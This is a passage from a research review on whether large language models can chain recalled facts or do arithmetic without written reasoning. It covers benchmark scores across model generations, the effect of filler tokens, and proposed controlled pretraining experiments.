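Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, therefore examined the models' internal processing. They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they checked whether mentioning the song strengthened the model's internal recall of Wonder. For the second, they checked whether strengthening that recall improved the model's use of stored information about his mother.

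The results varied a lot by type of relation. For some types, both steps showed up in more than 80% of the prompts, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were clearly better at the first step but no better at the second. One would expect this if the second step needs its own copy of the fact, which a network doesn't gain from size alone.

Balesni and colleagues also cite later work by Yang and others, which found that memorised answers to whole questions explain much, but not all, of the success on real facts.

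### Scores across model generations

Newer tests join unrelated facts to make memorisation unlikely. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning*, asks questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model must answer immediately, and any text before the answer counts as an error. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

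Some prompts add filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the answer. But the network computes at every token, so filler allows more parallel computation without adding layers. Repeating the question several times helps about as much.

| Model | Released | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, best reported | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, best reported |
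|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | – | 9.7% | – | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. A constant error rate per connection doesn't seem to explain this. If Gemini connected facts correctly 60% of the time, it would score 0.6² = 36% on three hops, close to the measured 34%, and 0.6³ = 22% on four. Transformers can learn to follow four-hop chains, though, since the small network of Yao and colleagues did.

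The Gemini scores are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer, limited the output to 20 tokens and counted a response as wrong if it included any reasoning. He estimates a slightly under 10% chance that unseen reasoning greatly inflated the scores. The model's failure on four-hop questions is some evidence that the method worked, since those questions are easy with written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 got over 95% of them right when it could reason.

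The trend is also uneven, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. The size of the improvement depends on which facts the questions test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on the original two-hop questions and Opus 4 scored 31%, but on questions about better-known facts they scored 53% and 52%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini recalling award winners unusually well, since many of the original questions involve them. Some of the apparent progress in chaining facts may therefore be progress in recalling them.

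### Side by side or one after another

Small networks found it much easier to compare two facts than to chain them, because they could look up both at the same time. Leading models show a similar difference. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When he asked for the element whose atomic number is the sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. Naming an element from its number is easy on its own, but here the model can't start until it has the sum. (The harder questions left out atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets don't match exactly.)

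In January 2023, Leo Gao, an AI researcher, doubted that a language model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without writing out steps. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

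Opus 4.5 can follow longer chains when it doesn't have to remember the facts. When Greenblatt gave it a table of all the possible facts for each hop and repeated the question and tables, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This agrees with what Balesni and colleagues found for facts in the prompt, and it suggests that much of the difficulty is in retrieving a second fact from the weights.

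### Equations and arithmetic

Calculations avoid the problem of recall, since the prompt can contain everything the model needs. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested three open-weight models on both calculations and questions that need recall. Each cell below gives the score without filler, then the score with it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
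|---|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% | 39%, 48% |
| Give the last letter of a recalled name | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% | – |
| Solve a chain of equations in the prompt | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% | 31%, 46% |

The equation problems have the form "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" DeepSeek V3 did better than Kimi K2 on these and worse on the other two tasks, so the ranking of models answering without reasoning depends on the task. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers incorrectly, Brauer and colleagues could still find both numbers in its internal states but not the total, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

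Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found even larger differences between tasks. Given ten examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B multiplied four-digit numbers with 90.6% accuracy, compared with about 1% for the small answer-only network of Bai and colleagues. But Qwen scored close to zero on problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. A product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, so the model may get several forward passes to write it, which could explain some of the difference.

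Low scores sometimes come from a change in how the model answers. When the filler consisted of animal names or colours, Qwen3.5's accuracy on multiplication also dropped to near zero, because it stopped giving short answers and wrote at length instead. From accuracy alone, this could look like an inability to multiply.

Long inputs remain a problem even in addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers and write just the answer. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. On longer numbers, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code. The models may have reasoned out of sight before answering, so their accuracy without any reasoning may be even lower. The small transformers of McLeish and colleagues, which used reversed digits and a position encoding designed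 for the task, did far better on long sums. For this kind of shift, a suitable design helped more than training on much more, and more varied, text.

### Why the trend is not a scaling curve

A scaling curve for answer-only training requires varying only the number of question-answer pairs, but almost everything changed between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro. The developers also don't publish how many such pairs either model trained on, so the models' results can't be plotted against that number.

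Several other changes could have raised the scores:

- Larger or differently designed networks. Size made little difference to how many multi-hop questions Yao and colleagues needed, but a larger pretrained model did far better on the equations of Lin, Xie and colleagues.
- More text that happens to combine facts, which adds variety as well as volume.
- More reasoning traces, both in pretraining and in later training that rewards models for reasoning well.
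- Test questions, or close relatives of them, in the training data.

Without filler, Kimi K2.5 scored 12 points higher than Kimi K2 on adding recalled numbers and 13 points higher on the equations. K2.5's developers had trained it to reason in writing and K2's had not, so Brauer and colleagues gave K2.5 an empty reasoning section to suppress its reasoning. That training may have improved its immediate answers, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes because K2.5 is a later model and may differ in other ways. The researchers also ran K2 in a compressed form for the addition task.

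The scores are still good evidence about what is possible, since one model that reliably combines unrelated facts without reasoning first shows that large transformers can do this. A failure is weaker evidence, because a different prompt may work, as adding filler did for Gemini on the question about Euler and the cube.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what answer-only data contributes, one would have to pretrain the same network from scratch several times and change one thing at a time:

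| Question | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Does volume help? | Number of distinct question-answer pairs | Kinds of question, traces, network, total training text |
| Does variety help? | Number of kinds of question | Number of pairs, traces, network, total training text |
| Do traces help immediate answers? | Whether the solutions include steps | Questions, answers, network, total training text |
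| Does size help? | Number of parameters | All the data |

Runs with fewer questions or no traces would include more ordinary text to make up the difference. Every run would also exclude certain facts from all multi-step text, so that the test could measure accuracy on both shifted and familiar kinds of question.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a model near the size of the leading ones. The closest is the work of Karmim and colleagues described earlier. Pretraining on text that combined facts about invented people helped small models answer new two-hop questions about those people. The models saw a second group of people only in single-fact biographies. Two-hop accuracy for that group stayed at 1% or 2% with all eight kinds of combined text, even where the model recalled about 80% of the group's single facts. A Llama-style network gave the same result. Without any combined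 text, a model with 774 million parameters did no better on the second group than one with 124 million.

This strongly supports the small-model findings in natural language, but it doesn't provide a scaling curve, because Karmim and colleagues varied the kind of combined text and kept its share of the training mix fixed at 70%. They also point out that real documents often mention related facts near each other, and their biographies can't show whether this has the same effect as text that deliberately combines facts.

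A cheaper experiment would answer part of the question. It would repeat the fine-tuning of Balesni and colleagues while raising the number of distinct two-hop questions from one for every three facts to the 18 per fact that Wang, Yue and colleagues reached. This would give a true scaling curve for answer-only fine-tuning of a pretrained model on invented facts that it can't have seen before. Balesni and colleagues suggest varying this ratio in future work.
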